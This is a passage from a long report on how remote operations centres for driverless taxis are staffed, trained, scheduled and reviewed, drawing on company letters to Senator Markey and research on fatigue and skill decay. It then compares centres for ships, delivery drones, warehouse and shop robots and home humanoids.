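|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Answers and paths within their certification; holding a stopped car | There is a crash, an injury or an emergency crew, or they cannot tell what is happening |
| Passenger support | What to tell the passenger; ending a trip | Someone is hurt, frightened or not responding |
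| Emergency specialist | Calling 911; whether a car moves after a crash; releasing it to police or firefighters | A second car has the same problem, or the case needs more people |
| Incident manager | Closing a district; parking cars; pausing the whole fleet | The cause is unknown, or the service is ready to restart |
| Engineer on call | Whether several failures share a cause; which software to withdraw | The fault could affect cars that are still driving |
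| Field crew | How to make the car safe and remove it | Police or firefighters are in charge of the scene |

Holding a car should require less authority than releasing it, except where the car is in danger or in somebody's way. Likewise, one person should be able to pause the fleet, but restarting it should require the incident manager and an engineer to agree. In the earlier power-cut example, about 200 cars have stopped after five minutes and about 475 after fifteen, so a manager who spends those ten minutes looking for an executive to approve a pause lets the number of stuck cars more than double.

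Covering one post around the clock takes about five employees, so a start-up with 20 cars cannot staff six teams overnight. One person can do several of the teams' jobs, but whoever answers the machines' requests should not also have to manage an emergency.

### Qualifications

All seven companies that replied to Senator Edward J. Markey check the people they hire, but in different ways. The table combines their letters with later answers to his office.

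| Company | Driving licence | Driving record | Drug and alcohol checks | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Local licence, so Philippine for staff there | Five clean years | At hiring, at random and on suspicion | Colour vision and spatial tests |
| Tesla | US, held for three years | Clean | Drug test at hiring; both at random, on suspicion and after accidents | Ride-hailing or similar experience preferred |
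| Aurora | US | Five years' driving, clean record | At hiring and on suspicion | Focus, decision-making and communication |
| May Mobility | US | Checked | Questionnaire and manager's assessment before each shift | Remote operations experience; relevant degree preferred |
| Motional | US, with a few exceptions | Not stated | If someone seems impaired | Not stated |
| Nuro | US | Clean | Regular drug tests | Not stated |
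| Zoox | US | Checked at hiring | Drug test at hiring | Computer and communication skills |

Agents may have to recognise flashing red lights, so a colour vision test is clearly useful, but only Waymo mentions one. Waymo also randomly tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. If it picks them afresh each time, about 9% go a year without a random test. Agents could easily lie on May Mobility's questionnaire, but it covers sleep as well as sobriety, and they complete it before every shift.

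None of the companies has shown that people who meet these requirements give better answers. A licence is a particularly indirect measure of that ability. Mutzenich's volunteers were all drivers, and on the monitor they still chose wrongly in about one scene in twelve. Aurora says it requires a licence so that it can check an applicant's driving record, which is a more practical reason. Motional makes exceptions for staff who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, which seems reasonable because someone who can't press a brake pedal may still judge a street scene well.

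### Training and pass marks

Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes classroom teaching, practice on a closed course and work observed by an instructor. That is roughly 340 hours if the company means calendar days and 480 if it means working days. May Mobility starts with a "multi-day bootcamp". Trainees must then pass assessments of their knowledge and simulator performance before they help live vehicles, first off public roads and then on them, under supervision. The other companies don't say in their letters how long training takes, and no company gives the number of hours.

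Waymo requires agents to show "mastery" of each type of request before they handle it live, and Tesla requires a "passing score", but neither explains how many mistakes a trainee may make. The only standard an outsider could check is Waymo's English requirement for overseas staff, which is level B2 (upper-intermediate) on the European scale.

A pass mark is useful only if the test has enough cases. A trainee who answers 30 recorded requests without a mistake could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row. At a minute each, that test would take five hours, which is short compared with 60 days of training. The test would also have to include difficult cases, such as those involving school buses, because 300 correct answers about parked vans would show very little about how a trainee handles them.

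### The dispute over staff in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, where contractors manage them under Waymo's supervision. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, confirmed this at a Senate hearing in February 2026. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) reports that Senator Markey called the arrangement "completely unacceptable". None of the other six companies uses overseas staff.

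The first objection from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey is that anyone who influences a car on American roads should have passed an American driving test, because the rules differ between countries. Waymo replies that its overseas agents hold valid Philippine licences, learn the road rules of the places they serve and retrain every six months. The most complex cases go to its American team.

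An American licence wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because traffic law varies by state and an agent in Michigan may advise a car in Texas. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, one version of the state's SB 1246 would have required remote assistants to hold a California licence. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* called this an arbitrary restriction based on geography. Testing every agent on the rules of each city they serve would address the concern more directly.

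Security is the second objection. In a letter to the companies, quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), Markey warned that overseas centres "may be more susceptible to physical takeover by hostile actors", who might then gain driver-like control of thousands of vehicles. Waymo's agents don't have driver-like control, and the company restricts entry to its centres and bans personal devices on the operations floor. An intruder could still send false answers, whether the centre is overseas or in Arizona. The difference is that American police can enter the Arizona centre, and American courts can order its staff to testify.

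The third objection is distance, but the extra tenth of a second each way matters little for advice to a stopped car.

Nobody has published evidence that the Philippine staff perform better or worse than those in the United States. Markey's office asks whether the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin had an American licence. That agent worked in Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff would not have prevented the mistake, though a single case doesn't show which group makes more mistakes. Waymo logs every interaction, so it could find out by randomly assigning the same types of request to both groups and having reviewers grade the answers without knowing which group gave them. The reviewers would need to grade about 7,700 answers from each group to reliably distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 1.5%.

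A good result would not resolve the argument about jurisdiction. Miller, who defends remote assistance in general, thinks working across borders makes accountability and oversight harder. Error rates also can't settle where the jobs should be, which is a political question. Waymo points out that its remote assistants are few compared with the mechanics, electricians and other workers it supports in American cities.

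Legislators have begun to make these choices without waiting for such evidence. According to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, the final California bill requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a US licence, but does not mention remote assistants. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) describes a federal bill that would require remote assistants for driverless trucks to be in the United States as well.

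### Nights, long shifts and breaks

Overseas staff could have one safety advantage. In winter, a shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in California runs from 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. in the Philippines, so staff there could cover the American night during their normal waking hours. Waymo has not said whether it does this. If it used its Philippine staff for the American morning, they would be working through their own night. The Event Response Team, which handles the worst crashes, is entirely US-based, so those that happen at 3 a.m. go to people on a night shift in any case.

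Night work seems to be riskier. In *Shift work, safety and productivity*, Folkard and Tucker (2003) combined studies of accidents and injuries, mostly in industry, and found that risk was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. Risk also rose over successive nights and was 36% higher on the fourth than on the first. It was more than a quarter higher on twelve-hour shifts than on eight-hour shifts.

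Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, up to four in a row. If the three effects multiply, the fourth 12-hour night is more than twice as risky as an eight-hour morning. This estimate is rough at best, because the figures mostly concern people hurt at work, and nobody has published how often remote assistants give wrong answers at different hours. Aurora's pattern also has the advantages of needing only two handovers a day and giving everyone at least three days off a week.

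Air traffic control is a closer comparison, because controllers also watch screens and make decisions that affect people elsewhere. Britain's rules allow controllers at most ten hours on duty, and two hours at the screen before a 30-minute break. They may work no more than two nights in a row, each of at most nine and a half hours, and must then have at least 54 hours off. Aurora's shifts would break these limits. But a controller has to keep aircraft apart minute by minute, while an Aurora truck is supposed to stay safe even if nobody answers. The case for shorter night shifts therefore rests on the risk that a tired specialist will give a wrong answer.

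The timing of breaks matters as well as their total length. Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003), in *Rest breaks and accident risk*, found that the risk of an industrial accident was about twice as high in the last half-hour of a two-hour stretch of work as in the first. May Mobility's schedule of ten minutes off after every 75 minutes of work fits this finding well. Tesla's two short breaks and lunch divide its shift into stretches of nearly two hours on average, although team leads can approve more breaks. Waymo lets agents log out whenever they are tired, and its software reassigns their work. This flexibility is useful, but tired people often misjudge how tired they are, so agents should also have fixed breaks.

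Staff also need a minimum rest period between shifts. In 2024 the American aviation regulator announced that air traffic controllers would get ten hours off between shifts and 12 before a midnight shift. Someone who finished Waymo's typical afternoon shift at 10 p.m. and started its morning shift at 5 a.m. would get only seven. Waymo doesn't say that it schedules people this way, but a company with staggered shifts should make sure that its scheduling software prevents such short breaks.

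A remote centre could reasonably start with night shifts of eight or nine hours, no more than two or three in a row, with a break at least every two hours. It can then test this schedule, because it records the time of every answer. If reviewers find more mistakes at 4 a.m. than at 4 p.m. on similar requests, the shifts are too long or there are too few breaks.

Staff also have to feel able to admit that they are tired. Aurora promises not to punish anyone for reporting fatigue, and May Mobility treats taking a tired agent off duty as non-disciplinary. Tesla does not make operators continue if they report fatigue, but it also warns in its letter that drowsiness can lead to dismissal, which may discourage operators from reporting it.

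### Handing over a shift

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180, shows how a bad handover can contribute to a disaster. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report, the night operator who had begun filling a tower left before the end of the shift, and the day crew could learn very little from the log about what they were taking over. They kept adding liquid until the tower overflowed. The man at the control board had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

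A remote assistant who answers one-minute questions has little to hand over. The incident manager and the emergency specialists have much more, such as which streets are closed, which cars are waiting for a crew and any promises made to the fire department. The outgoing and incoming staff should go through this list and look at the live map together, and the incoming person should repeat back the important points. Waymo's shifts overlap by an hour, which leaves plenty of time for this.

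Specialists should not hand over in the middle of an emergency just because their shift has ended. The outgoing specialist can finish the case while the replacement takes new ones. If the emergency will last for hours, the replacement should first watch and listen for a while, then take over at a quiet moment and tell everyone on the call.

### Designing the centre and testing its staffing

ISO 11064 is the international standard for the ergonomic design of control centres. Its seven parts cover general principles, the arrangement of rooms, the layout of the control room, workstations, displays and controls, the environment (such as light and noise) and evaluation. Designers who follow it first work out what people will have to do in normal operation and in emergencies. They then divide the tasks between people and machines, and only then plan jobs, rooms and screens. They involve future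 users throughout, and keep testing and revising the design after the centre opens.

For a taxi centre, this would mean considering the school bus question and the injured passenger before ordering desks. The centre might find that a specialist on the phone to a fire crew needs quiet but must also be able to catch the incident manager's eye. May Mobility has noise-dampening materials, and Aurora limits irrelevant conversation in the room. Both measures probably help during a busy hour, though a little conversation may keep people awake on a long, quiet night. The standard does not specify how many people a centre needs.

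In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published a method for testing whether the people on shift could handle a dangerous situation. The consultancy Entec developed it for chemical plants, where companies had been cutting control-room staff. An assessment team, which includes operators, picks dangerous scenarios and the worst times for them to happen. For each scenario, the team answers yes-or-no questions about whether the people on shift could detect the problem, diagnose it and bring the plant to a safe state in time. The questions also cover distractions, communication links and whether colleagues who have to help can arrive soon enough.

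The team then rates factors that are harder to time, such as training, fatigue, teamwork and people's willingness to start an emergency shutdown. Each has a "ladder" of descriptions from poor to good practice, with a line marking the lowest acceptable rung.

The method can be applied to the example fleet at 3 a.m., when 300 cars are out and eight operators are on duty. Suppose a power cut triples the cars' requests to 15 a minute just as a taxi crashes and injures its passenger. One operator stays on the line with the passenger and the ambulance service, and the other seven can answer only seven requests a minute between them. About 60 cars are stopped after ten minutes and the number eventually approaches 160, so the night shift fails the test.

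One solution is to add eight night operators, which would take about 40 employees if the company fills the posts around the clock. The centre could also pass the assessment without more staff if an incident manager on the same shift parks half the fleet within five minutes, provided that the cars have somewhere to park. The result then depends on whether the manager notices in time and is willing to act, and a manager whose boss complained about the last false alarm will probably wait. The rating for willingness is therefore as important as the arithmetic.

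### Reviewing decisions

All seven companies say they log what their remote staff do. At Waymo, reviewers grade a sample of each agent's work and team leads hold monthly coaching sessions. Tesla audits randomly chosen cases, and May Mobility searches its database for sessions that staff could have handled better.

A small random sample misses most mistakes. An operator in the earlier example handles about 50 requests an hour, or perhaps 6,000 a month. An operator who gets 1% wrong makes about 60 mistakes a month, but if a reviewer checks only 50 requests, the sample will contain none of those mistakes in about six months out of ten. Reviewers should also pick cases by their consequences, such as answers that the car rejected, answers given just before a crash or complaint, and any answer that let a car pass a school bus.

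How a centre measures its agents' performance affects how they work. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, and Motional measures successful completion and the time taken to connect and resolve a request. Speed is important when cars are waiting in traffic, but pressure to be quick gives agents a reason to guess. If the picture was unclear, answering "cannot tell" and calling a colleague should count as a good result.

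Waymo also imposes "instant decertification for mistakes", and agents must retrain before they return to live work. This protects the next car they would have helped, but if they see it as a punishment, they have less reason to report a mistake that nobody else has noticed. Aurora investigates how an error happened and may then change its tools or procedures. That approach would suit the Austin case, where the car's message had combined two questions, because retraining the agent would have left the flawed message in place for everybody else.

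In 2025 Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, audit its programme. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and, according to Waymo, confirmed that its practices followed an industry guide to remote assistance. Such an audit can show that a company has a sound process for training and review, but it doesn't measure how often the agents are right.

### Sending solved cases back to engineers

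Records of requests for help are useful to engineers because each request marks something the software could not settle alone. Motional turns paths that people have reviewed into training data and shares the lessons across its fleet. Aurora uses recorded sessions to improve its product and its policies.

A second person should check an answer before anyone trains software on it. Otherwise, training on the "No" from Austin could lead a whole fleet to treat a bus with its stop arms out as an ordinary vehicle. To help engineers decide which problems to fix first, the centre can rank types of request by the operator time they take and, separately, by the harm a wrong answer could do. A question that comes up only twice a month belongs near the top of the engineers' list if a wrong answer could endanger a child, even though fixing the problem saves almost no staff time.

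### How skills fade

As the software improves, the cars request help less often per mile. Individual operators may be just as busy, because the fleet grows or the company cuts staff, but the easy requests tend to disappear first. Operators then handle a larger share of hard cases, but see each particular kind of problem less often. The operator in the example handles nearly 80,000 requests a year, so a type of request that makes up one in 100,000 would reach that person less than once a year on average. Serious crashes may be rarer still.

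People lose skills they don't use. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined earlier experiments and found that after more than a year without practice, performance was about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training. Skills that depended on thinking and accuracy faded more than physical ones.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found a similar difference when they put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off various automatic systems. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. A remote assistant's work is almost entirely this kind of thinking, so it is probably more vulnerable to lack of practice than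 steering is.

Waymo recertifies its agents every six months, which can catch some of this loss but leaves plenty of time for it to happen between tests. Its trainees already practise on recordings of real events, and May Mobility turns badly handled cases into simulations for its agents. Centres could use the same material to give each operator a few rare cases every week, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand or a passenger who doesn't answer. Some should arrive without warning at the end of a night shift, when real cases will be hardest to handle.

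Emergency specialists and incident managers also need to practise together, because much of their work is passing information to one another. A drill could start with a crash, add a second car with the same fault ten minutes later, and test whether anyone connects the two and pauses the fleet. Waymo says its incident teams plan and prepare for crises, but none of the seven letters describes such a drill or gives its results.

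Practice takes people away from live work. An hour a week is 2.5% of a full-time job, so a centre with 150 employees would need about four more to cover the lost time.

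## How do centres for ships, drones, warehouse robots and humanoids differ?

A centre for driverless taxis can rely on queues, pooled staff and second opinions because a car can usually stop and wait for an answer. A drone cannot wait in the air for long, and a walking robot may fall over if someone switches it off. The table compares the machines by four properties that largely determine the kind of centre each needs.

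| Machine | Is stopping safe? | Time for a person to act | Harm an error can do | Who is nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Usually, but it may block a street | Seconds to minutes | Death or injury | Passengers and passers-by |
| Cargo ship | In open water, until it drifts | Minutes near land, hours at sea | Collision, grounding, pollution | Often nobody for hours |
| Delivery drone | Only on the ground | Until the reserve battery runs low | Injury below, or a mid-air collision | Strangers on the ground |
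| Parcel-picking robot | Yes | No safety limit, but delays cost output | A damaged or missorted parcel | Warehouse staff |
| Shop-shelf robot | Yes | Minutes or longer | A spilled drink | Shop staff |
| Home humanoid | Only once it is sitting, kneeling or braced | None during a fall, minutes once it is stable | Injury, breakage, loss of privacy | The household, or nobody |

### Ships

A ship moves slowly but takes a long time to stop, and wind and current keep moving it afterwards. If it loses power two nautical miles off the coast and drifts towards land at one knot, people have two hours to act. In the middle of a channel 200 metres wide, it would run aground in little more than three minutes at the same drift speed. A tug 40 nautical miles away, travelling at 12 knots, needs over three hours to arrive, so on-site recovery often comes too late for a ship near land.

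The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July, but governments can choose whether to apply it. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). IMO expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

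IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) defines a remote operations centre as a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. The centre should hold a separate certificate for every ship it operates, and each ship should have its own document setting out the minimum staff. A centre with several ships also needs a plan for dividing watches and other tasks among them, and every government that issued one of the staffing documents has to approve the plan. If a government has approved a centre for one ship, adding a second may reopen that approval. Waymo's shared pool of agents would be awkward to run this way, because the number available to one car depends on what all the other cars are doing.

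A ship that can no longer stay within its operating limits enters a fallback state, the counterpart of the minimal risk condition. Designers define these states in advance, and a ship may need several. Holding position could be right in open water, while anchoring may be better near a shore, so anchors should work remotely or automatically in an emergency. A fallback state should not itself create an intolerable risk. This principle would answer much of Tandon and colleagues' objection to driverless cars, that stopping can itself cause harm.

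Every ship under the code has a human master, the captain responsible for its safe operation, however much the software does. The master approves the voyage plan, has access to every alert and must have the means to intervene. The override for the navigation system must be simple, immediate and independent of that system. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment. A new master needs enough time to understand the situation before accepting responsibility. Only one place can control the ship at a time, and displays in the centre and on board show which one.

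A ship's master may work from the centre, but only if nobody is on board. The duty to help people in distress at sea still applies, so the ship needs rescue equipment that works without a crew and a way for anyone it picks up to talk to the centre. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those that the international convention on seafarers' training requires, plus training in remote operation.

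The code sets no maximum number of ships per master and no limit on latency, the figures a planner would most want. It requires only that staff and connections be sufficient, and each government decides what that means.

Norway had a working centre before the code existed. Massterly, which the Norwegian companies Kongsberg and Wilhelmsen founded in 2018, set one up in Horten, on the Oslo Fjord. Its ships have included the Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship that entered commercial service in 2022, and two electric vessels that carry lorry trailers across the fjord for the grocery wholesaler Asko. All three started with people on board, and the plan was to move tasks ashore in stages. Under the code's rule about the master, a centre like this could share watches with the crew early on but could not take command until everyone had left the ship.

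A ship also depends on the port it is heading for. Jacobsen and colleagues imagine a port whose scheduling software loses contact with its remote staff while several container ships approach. If the software pauses docking, the ships queue and waste fuel. If it keeps to the old schedule, it may fail to account for worsening weather or a ship that urgently needs a berth. They suggest letting the software reassign berths on its own and flag its low-confidence decisions for staff to check after reconnecting. The proposal has not been tested in a trial, and a port would have to decide before the link fails how much authority to give the software.

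### Drones

A drone uses energy just to stay in the air, so waiting for an operator's answer uses up energy it needs to reach a safe landing place. A rotor drone can hover in place while it waits, but a fixed-wing drone has to circle because it needs to keep moving to generate lift.

Suppose a drone cruises at 90 km/h in still air, has three minutes of reserve and uses as much power hovering as cruising. The table shows how far it can still fly if it waits before diverting.

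| Wait before diverting | Distance it can still fly | Area within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 km | 64 km² |
| 1 minute | 3 km | 28 km² |
| 2 minutes | 1.5 km | 7 km² |

A two-minute wait rules out nearly nine-tenths of the area where the drone could have landed. In the earlier example of a citywide surge, a typical taxi waited half an hour for help, and no small drone could wait that long. The drone needs a landing plan it can follow without an answer from the centre, such as the stored rooftops in Ganai and colleagues' system. In a surge, the centre's most useful step is to stop launching drones.

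American rules for these flights were about to change in early December 2026. The ordinary rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, requires someone to keep the aircraft in sight. A company needs special permission to fly further, and if it delivers goods for other people, it also needs an air carrier certificate under Part 135. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, counts seven drone operators with that certificate in its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026).

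The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would let qualified companies routinely fly drones beyond the operator's sight without case-by-case waivers, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. A White House office was still reviewing it on 3 December, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

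The proposal would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* says an operations supervisor would have final authority over the safety of all the company's drones. AirData's *Part 108* says a flight coordinator would monitor live flights, intervene when necessary and be able to oversee several aircraft. However, SkyTrade, which publishes a guide to drone law, reads the proposal as requiring a coordinator only where the manufacturer's instructions do. If that is right, the drone's maker would largely decide whether anyone has to watch a flight, and would have an incentive not to require it, because a drone that needs fewer staff is easier to sell.

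In some circumstances, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones, except around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Ryan adds that the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft communicate and avoid each other. A coordinator on the ground could do little to close those gaps. A drone at 90 km/h and a light aircraft at 200 km/h, flying towards each other, cover the last kilometre between them in about 12 seconds. Mutzenich's volunteers needed half that time just to judge a stationary street scene, so the drone has to avoid the other aircraft by itself.

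Drone companies disclose little about their staffing. According to press reports, a pilot at Wing, the delivery company owned by Google's parent, can oversee at most 32 aircraft. That limit doesn't show how many aircraft a pilot usually oversees or how often pilots intervene.

### Warehouse robots

A robot arm that sorts parcels can stop at any moment without endangering anyone, but the parcels behind it have to wait. The American company Plus One Robotics makes vision software for such arms, and its customers include UPS, FedEx and DHL. Its remote staff, called crew chiefs, are available around the clock.

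If the software's confidence in its next pick falls below a threshold, it requests help from a crew chief, who looks at the robot's camera image and indicates which parcel to take. The arm then carries on. This is remote assistance in its simplest form. Erik Nieves, the company's chief executive, told Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that a stopped robot is rarely broken and that "most of the time, it's just confused". An intervention takes about six seconds, and Nieves doesn't expect that to get much shorter.

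Plus One Robotics' *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* gives further company figures from a sample of 60 robots at five customers. Remote staff stepped in on 3.8 million of 250 million picks (1.5%). They responded within two to five seconds, and the robot stood still for five to ten seconds. Staff could fix more than 98% of problems remotely.

These figures give a rough estimate of the staff required. If the sample covers one year, which the company implies but doesn't state, 3.8 million interventions of six seconds add up to about 6,300 hours, so on average the 60 robots together kept less than one crew chief busy. More people are needed at peak times. Nieves puts the robots' working speed at 25 or more picks a minute. If all 60 worked at 25 picks a minute, they would send about 23 requests a minute, and by the formula used earlier for taxis, four crew chiefs could answer them with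 an average wait of under a second.

The company's claims about savings are harder to accept. It puts the cost of 300,000 interventions at $15 million if local staff make them and $750,000 if remote staff do, a saving of $47.50 each. At that rate, making 3.8 million interventions remotely would have saved about $180 million, but the company reports a saving of nearly $5 million in 2023 and doesn't explain the difference.

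Local staff are still necessary. If 2% of the problems in the sample needed someone on site, that was about 76,000 cases, or three or four a day for each robot. A crew chief may notice that repeated failures come from a worn suction cup and work around it for a while, but somebody in the building has to replace the cup. In a warehouse of 500,000 square feet (46,000 square metres), that person may have a long walk, so it makes sense to try remote help first.

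Sometimes it is best to deal with a problem later. When a robot arm picks up two parcels at once, a system that Plus One developed for carriers such as DHL runs the conveyor backwards and drops them into a reject bin. The robot keeps picking, and an employee sorts the two parcels by hand later.

Nieves also doesn't want the software to learn from every intervention. If a box bursts, a robot might learn to pick up the loose contents one by one and send them to a sorting machine that can only handle parcels.

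### Shop robots in Japan, helped from Manila

Telexistence, a Tokyo start-up, makes robots that restock shelves from the back rooms of more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson shops. Around 60 employees of Astro Robotics watch the robots day and night from an office in Manila, according to a Rest of World article quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* put the number of workers at just over 30 in December 2023.

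If a robot drops a can, one of the centre's staff puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to recover it. This teleoperation takes more skill and time than pointing at a parcel on a screen. The advantage for the shop, as Oitzman of The Robot Report notes, is that its own employees don't have to do anything.

Published intervention rates for Telexistence's robots differ. When Telexistence announced the rollout, NVIDIA, whose computers run the robots, put automatic restocking at over 98%, which implies that staff help with less than 2%. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, a summary of the Rest of World article, reports that staff step in about 4% of the time. Neither source gives the average length of an intervention.

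The phrase "4% of the time" probably refers to a share of tasks, not hours. Holistic News reports that one operator supervises up to 50 robots, but if each robot needed help for 4% of its working hours, 50 robots would keep two operators busy. The total staff would also be too small. Sixty employees can fill about 12 posts around the clock, and 300 robots working day and night would occupy all 12 on average, leaving no spare capacity.

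The arguments about Waymo's staff in the Philippines mostly don't apply here. A wrong or malicious command could spill drinks or damage stock, but not send a vehicle into traffic. Distance also matters little, because a dropped drink doesn't need an immediate response. The main objection is about the treatment of the workers, who earn $250 to $315 a month and, according to Slashdot, are also training the software meant to replace them.

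### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

A car or a wheeled robot stands still without power. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so if someone cuts the power while it is standing or walking, it may collapse or topple. A rigid pole tipping over gives an idea of how much time there is. For small angles, the lean grows as follows:

lean after *t* seconds = starting lean × cosh(*t*/*T*), where *T* = √(*h*/*g*)

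Here *h* is the height of the centre of mass, *g* is gravitational acceleration, and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. With a centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, *T* is about 0.3 seconds, and a 2-degree lean grows to 45 degrees in just over a second.

NEO, a home robot from the Norwegian-American company 1X, weighs about 30 kilograms and is 1.68 metres tall, according to manufacturer's figures cited in *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026). Its body is soft, but a fall would still be roughly like dropping a 30-kilogram weight from waist height, possibly onto a child or a pet.

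An emergency stop for a humanoid should therefore make it freeze its arms, then sit or kneel, and only then cut the power. But a robot on a staircase or holding a pan of hot oil can't kneel safely. A remote operator can't balance the robot, because its lean may grow by half in the time it takes a picture to reach the centre and a command to come back. The onboard software has to keep the robot upright, whoever is controlling its arms.

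### Why two arms are hard to control remotely

A remote driver controls a vehicle's direction and speed, but the humanoid NEO has seven independent movements in each arm and 22 in each hand, a total of 58. No joystick can handle that many, so companies make the robot copy the operator's movements. At IO-AI Tech, a start-up near Shenzhen, workers in headsets and motion-tracking gear steer humanoids meant for factories and convenience shops, according to *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job*, a news article reposted by the University of Georgia.

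Copying the operator's movements works only as well as the operator can judge what the robot is touching. As Gao and colleagues point out, a picture can show an object's shape but leave its weight and friction uncertain, and the robot's own arm may hide the object as it reaches. Delay adds to the problem when the robot is reaching for something like a wine glass, though it matters little when the robot is waving. If the hand moves at 20 centimetres a second and the full loop takes 0.3 seconds, it travels six centimetres before the operator can see the effect of a command.

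Using both arms on one object is harder still, because the hands push against each other through it. Suppose a robot holds a stiff tray that compresses by one millimetre for every five newtons of force. If the operator's hands drift one centimetre too close together, the robot squeezes the tray with 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. A person carrying the tray would feel this immediately and relax, but an operator without touch feedback doesn't notice until something bends or slips.

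The best remedy is probably to leave fine control to the robot. According to 凤凰网科技, NEO's fingers measure pressure and detect slipping, and if a grape starts to slide, the hand can turn instead of squeezing harder. An operator could choose the grape and where to put it while the robot controls its grip. It is uncertain how soon this will work for ordinary chores. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, considers NEO's hands impressive but thinks the robot still needs reliable autonomy.

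### Remote staff in the home

1X offers its humanoid robot NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. In July, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported that the robot was due in American homes in late 2026 and that operators would control it at first, which raised doubts about privacy. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described it as already on sale but controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. Neither article gives the number of hours a day that customers can expect an operator's help.

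At this price, each customer probably gets few hours of an operator's time. An American operator who costs $20 an hour would use up a $499 subscription in 25 hours, or about 50 minutes a day, before the company paid for the robot itself. At the wages reported for Manila, the same money would buy roughly 300 hours. This gives makers a strong reason to move the work abroad, and customers a good reason to ask who is watching through the robot's camera and from where.

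When 1X opened orders in October 2025, it said operators could not take control without the owner's approval. Owners could also mark parts of the home as off limits, and software could blur people in the picture. These protections are sensible, but they are the company's own promises, and each has gaps.

The owner's approval doesn't cover everyone else in the home. A guest, a cleaner or a teenager may not know that a stranger is watching through the robot's cameras, so the robot needs an obvious signal, such as a coloured light, when a person is connected. The company should also need separate permission to keep the recording and train software on it, and the owner should be able to refuse that and still get remote help.

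Blurring can conflict with safety. An operator moving a 30-kilogram robot has to know if a toddler is beside it, and a blurred shape on the floor could be a pile of laundry or someone who has collapsed. The software could replace people with plain outlines, which hide faces and clothing but show each person's position and posture.

Requiring the household's approval is a problem if a robot gets stuck against a radiator at 3 a.m., because the centre may have to act while everyone is asleep. The company and the owner could agree in advance on separate permissions for looking and moving. At night the centre would receive only data such as battery level, temperature and posture, with the cameras off. It could always order the robot to sit down and switch off, but it would have to ring the owner before turning on a camera. If the owner didn't answer, the robot would stay where it was unless there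 was a sign of danger, such as smoke, that the owner had agreed to treat as an exception.

### Which practices carry over

Taxi companies could usefully copy the ships' several fallback states, each suited to a different place. A car would then have one planned response for a side street and others for a tunnel or a level crossing. Companies could also adapt the rule in the ships' code that an abnormal situation affecting more than one ship should raise an alarm. They would need a higher threshold, since some of their cars share a problem every day, but the same idea would help staff link the same fault in two distant cars.

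Humanoid makers could adopt the rule that only one place controls the machine at a time and everyone can see which, because in a kitchen the owner, the software and a remote operator may all try to direct the same arm. A car that pulls into a parking bay and a drone that lands early serve the same purpose as the warehouse reject bin. They move the problem out of the way so that a person can deal with it without hurrying.

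Staffing ratios for one type of machine don't apply to others. One operator can plausibly oversee 50 shop robots because a robot can wait and its mistakes have minor consequences, but that is no evidence that one person could safely look after 50 drones or even two ships. An emergency button that cuts the power works well for a robot on a fixed base but badly for one on two legs or in the air. Centres for workplace robots can also rely on local staff, such as trained warehouse employees a few minutes away, whereas a household may have only an elderly owner who can't lift 30 kilograms.

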